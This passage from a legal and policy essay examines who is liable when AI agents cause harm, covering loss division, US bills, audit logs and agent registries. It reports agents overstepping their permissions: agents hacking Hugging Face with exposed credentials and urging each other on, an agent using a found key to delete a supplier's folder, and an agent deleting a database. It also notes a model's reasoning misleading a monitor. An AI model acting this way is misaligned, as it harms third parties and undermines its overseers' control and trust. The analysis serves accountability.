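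In the Hugging Face incident, the agents also influenced one another. They left each other messages, and some adopted other agents' goals. One agent recognised that it should not attack Hugging Face and paused until another agent gave it a deadline and told it to go ahead. All the agents were OpenAI's, so there was no doubt about who had deployed them. If they had belonged to different companies, a victim would have needed to know whose agent sent the message as well as whose agent acted on it.

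### Dividing the loss in Case B

Suppose the retailer's agent runs on a platform and uses a separate developer's model. The retailer tells the agent to remove duplicate files. When the agent cannot open one folder, it finds an access key in an old file and uses it to delete the folder. The folder held the supplier's current product specifications, which cost £40,000 to replace.

Each company could have prevented this. The retailer left the key where the agent could find it. The platform did not ask for confirmation before erasing a whole folder. The developer knew from testing that its model often worked around missing permissions but did not warn its customers. A judge finds all three careless and puts 50% of the responsibility on the retailer, 30% on the platform and 20% on the developer.

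| Rule | Whom the supplier must sue | Recovery if all can pay | Recovery if the retailer has only £10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer alone | The retailer | £40,000 | £10,000 |
| Joint liability | Any of the three | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Each pays for the choice it controlled | All three | £40,000 | £30,000 |

Making the deployer solely liable is the simplest rule for the supplier, which already knows the retailer but may not know of the developer. It also gives the retailer a reason to protect its keys. But the platform and the developer pay nothing unless their contracts with the retailer require it, and companies that write the standard terms seldom accept liability in them.

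Under joint liability, the supplier can collect the full £40,000 from one company, which can then recover the others' shares. If the retailer has only £10,000, the platform and the developer must cover the other £30,000. If they split it in proportion to their responsibility, the platform pays £18,000 and the developer pays £12,000, which is £4,000 more than the developer's own share. That is hard on the developer, but it would be worse to leave the loss with the supplier, which did nothing wrong.

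The rule based on control follows Kolt's idea of placing liability on whoever could have prevented the harm. Brinsa similarly argues that responsibility should follow whoever designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. In this example, any one of three precautions would have saved the files. If a court had to pick a single relevant choice, each company would blame the other two, as in the PocketOS dispute. Dividing the loss avoids an arbitrary choice but requires the supplier to prove what happened inside three companies.

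It would be better to use control to divide the loss among the companies. The supplier could recover everything from the retailer, which could then claim £12,000 from the platform and £8,000 from the developer. If the retailer could not pay, the supplier could claim from the other two. Any dispute about the records would then be between the companies that hold them. The main weakness is that a small retailer might be unable to afford to sue a large developer, so a legislature would probably also have to stop developers from excluding such claims in their standard terms.

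### The official response in the United States

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he criticised the habit of describing AI agents like people, which he saw as an attempt to shield companies from liability, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool.

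Ferguson is right that software should not be a scapegoat, but his example is the easy case. Nobody told PocketOS's agent to delete the database. His position is stronger if it rests on the decision to run the agent and on the access it had, because somebody chose both, even if the agent then did something nobody chose. The FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. By the end of October it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

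The White House is relying mainly on lawsuits to keep AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, points out that it is unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it is liable under existing law. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warned that an agent might do something criminal by human standards and that nobody might be liable for it under existing law. In that case, the threat of a lawsuit would not deter anyone.

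On 9 October a White House body called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. In December six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Auditors may find weak controls, but the arrangement does not give an injured company grounds to sue.

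Members of Congress have proposed two ways of filling the gap. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act by 1 October (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It would amend the hacking statute and impose criminal and civil liability. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

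The developer's test would be fairly easy to apply to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability, so it could hardly deny knowing about that ability, and the dispute would be over whether its precautions were reasonable. The operator's test requires much more knowledge, and a business like PocketOS would rarely meet it. The bill would help the supplier in Case B only if a court treated the agent's use of the stray key as hacking.

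Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act a few days later. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This goes further than California's AB 316, which removes the excuse that the AI acted autonomously but still requires the claimant to prove negligence. The bill would also place the loss on the developer, whereas a deployer-only rule would place it on the deployer. A developer can spread the cost across all its customers, but a strict rule might leave a retailer with little reason to keep its keys safe.

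Both proposals face political obstacles. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with the White House and much of his own party over new AI regulation. Trahan's text was still a draft in October.

California sued OpenAI under existing law on 16 November 2026, Blycha and colleagues report. The state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it made misleading statements about safety. Because the claim is about OpenAI's own conduct, the state does not need to attribute the intrusion to OpenAI as if an employee had carried it out.

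### What a log can show

Ferguson said "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean that companies will need tamper-proof logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had, and what limits the company enforced. In Case B, such a log would show that the retailer asked for duplicates to be removed, that the agent had no permission to open the folder, and that it then used a key from another file. A judge could use those entries to trace each company's contribution.

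The incidents showed that the explanations in an agent's logs can be unreliable. PocketOS's agent listed the safety rules it had broken in what Crane called a confession, but it wrote this afterward in answer to a question, so it is weak evidence of why the agent deleted anything. A model's reasoning at the time can mislead too. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic later regretted having treated such statements as proof of what the model believed. The same reasoning misled one of the automated monitors Anthropic tested on the transcript. A log should therefore record the agent's actions and permissions separately from its explanations.

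Finding the right entry can also take a lot of work. Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts, and the January incident was discovered only in August, when the company was gathering records for METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found no other incident as serious. A small retailer could not run a search that large, though it would have far fewer records to check.

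The injured party may not know it has been harmed. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed the intrusion. They learned of it because Anthropic searched its own logs and told them, which a less scrupulous operator could have chosen not to do.

### Identifiers and registration

An outsider cannot identify a defendant from an agent's log without knowing which legal person the agent acts for. Blycha and colleagues explain that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it the authority it used.

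In the PocketOS case, the token was genuine, so to Railway the request looked like PocketOS deleting its own data. The Hugging Face case was worse, because the agents used credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online. Anyone who traced those credentials would have found another victim. An identifier is useful for attribution only if it belongs to the agent and its deployer and other agents cannot easily obtain it.

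The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026, would create such identifiers by registration. An independent registry would record each AI system as a legal object tied to one or more identified legal persons. A machine-readable legal instrument, cryptographically attached to the entry, would state what the system may do. Software would check each act against that instrument as the act takes place, taking account of current law, and keep a record. The registry could also withdraw the system's authority.

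In Case B, the retailer would register its agent under its own name, with an instrument that allowed it to delete duplicates only from the retailer's folders. If the agent tried to delete the supplier's folder, the check should block the deletion. If the check failed, the supplier could still look up who had registered the agent and what authority it had. A second entry could identify the platform or the developer, which would reveal a shadow principal.

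The check would work well for a limit such as "these folders only". A limit such as "nothing important" would require software to make another judgement, and it could make the same mistake as the agent. But two parts of the proposal, a named legal person and a written statement of authority, would be valuable even without the rest.

### When the deployer has dissolved or is unknown

Suppose the retailer is dissolved, but it has paid the platform a year in advance and nobody switches the agent off. Two months later the agent deletes the supplier's files, and the supplier cannot sue the retailer because the company no longer exists.

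English law partly solves this problem by allowing a court to restore a dissolved company to the register, after which the law treats the company as if it had never been dissolved. The supplier would then have a defendant, but probably one without money, so the claim would be worth bringing mainly if the retailer had insurance. When a legislature abolishes a public body, it usually transfers the body's liabilities to a successor, so the benefits claimant in Case A would probably still have someone to sue.

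A rule based on control works better here than a deployer-only rule. After the dissolution, only the platform could stop the agent, and it could have learned from the public companies register that its customer no longer existed. The law could reasonably require a platform to suspend an agent when the agent's registered deployer ceases to exist, and hold the platform liable for the harm if it does not. A registry linked to the companies register could notify the platform automatically. It could also require deployers of riskier agents to hold insurance that continues after dissolution, because registration alone does not compensate anyone for harm.

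Attribution is harder when the deployer is unknown. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own models four days later. If OpenAI had not come forward, Hugging Face would have had to trace the deployer through the services the agents had used. In England, a court can order a business that has become involved in someone else's wrongdoing to identify its customer. That may be enough when a hosting company or model provider keeps account records. It does not help if the deployer runs a downloaded model on its own hardware, because there may then be no provider with a customer to identify.

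### Cost, privacy and evasion

Registration would cost least if each deployment had one entry. Operators can start many copies of an agent at once, and 葉 puts the number involved in the Hugging Face incident at about 1,200. Registering each copy separately at £10 would have cost £12,000, and Hugging Face would have learned no more than from a single entry naming OpenAI. Checking every act and keeping the records would cost more than registration. That may be worthwhile when an agent deletes a supplier's data, but not when it looks up the weather, so a sensible scheme would cover only acts that bind other people or could seriously harm them.

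Privacy is a stronger objection. If anyone could look up the person behind a shopping assistant, shops could track a customer's purchases, including medicine. The logs would also contain her conversations. Vehicle registration suggests a compromise. Anyone can read a number plate, but in the UK a member of the public needs a reasonable cause to obtain the keeper's details. A registry could similarly show a code to everyone and release the name only to an injured party or a court. The database would still attract thieves and governments that want the data, which is a reason to store the logs with deployers and keep only names and the scope of each agent's authority in the registry.

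People who intend harm will not register, or will do so through a shell company. As a partial remedy, Blycha and colleagues propose that organisations admit only registered agents, so that an unregistered one could not easily buy, sell or open an account. They still list participants outside the framework as one of its limits.

Refusing admission to agents stops only those that request it. The agents at Hugging Face got in by using other people's credentials and exploiting software flaws, and OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. Even a universal registry would probably not have kept them out or revealed whose they were. Hugging Face learned whose they were from OpenAI, which is a good argument for a legal duty to tell victims promptly, with a penalty large enough to deter silence.
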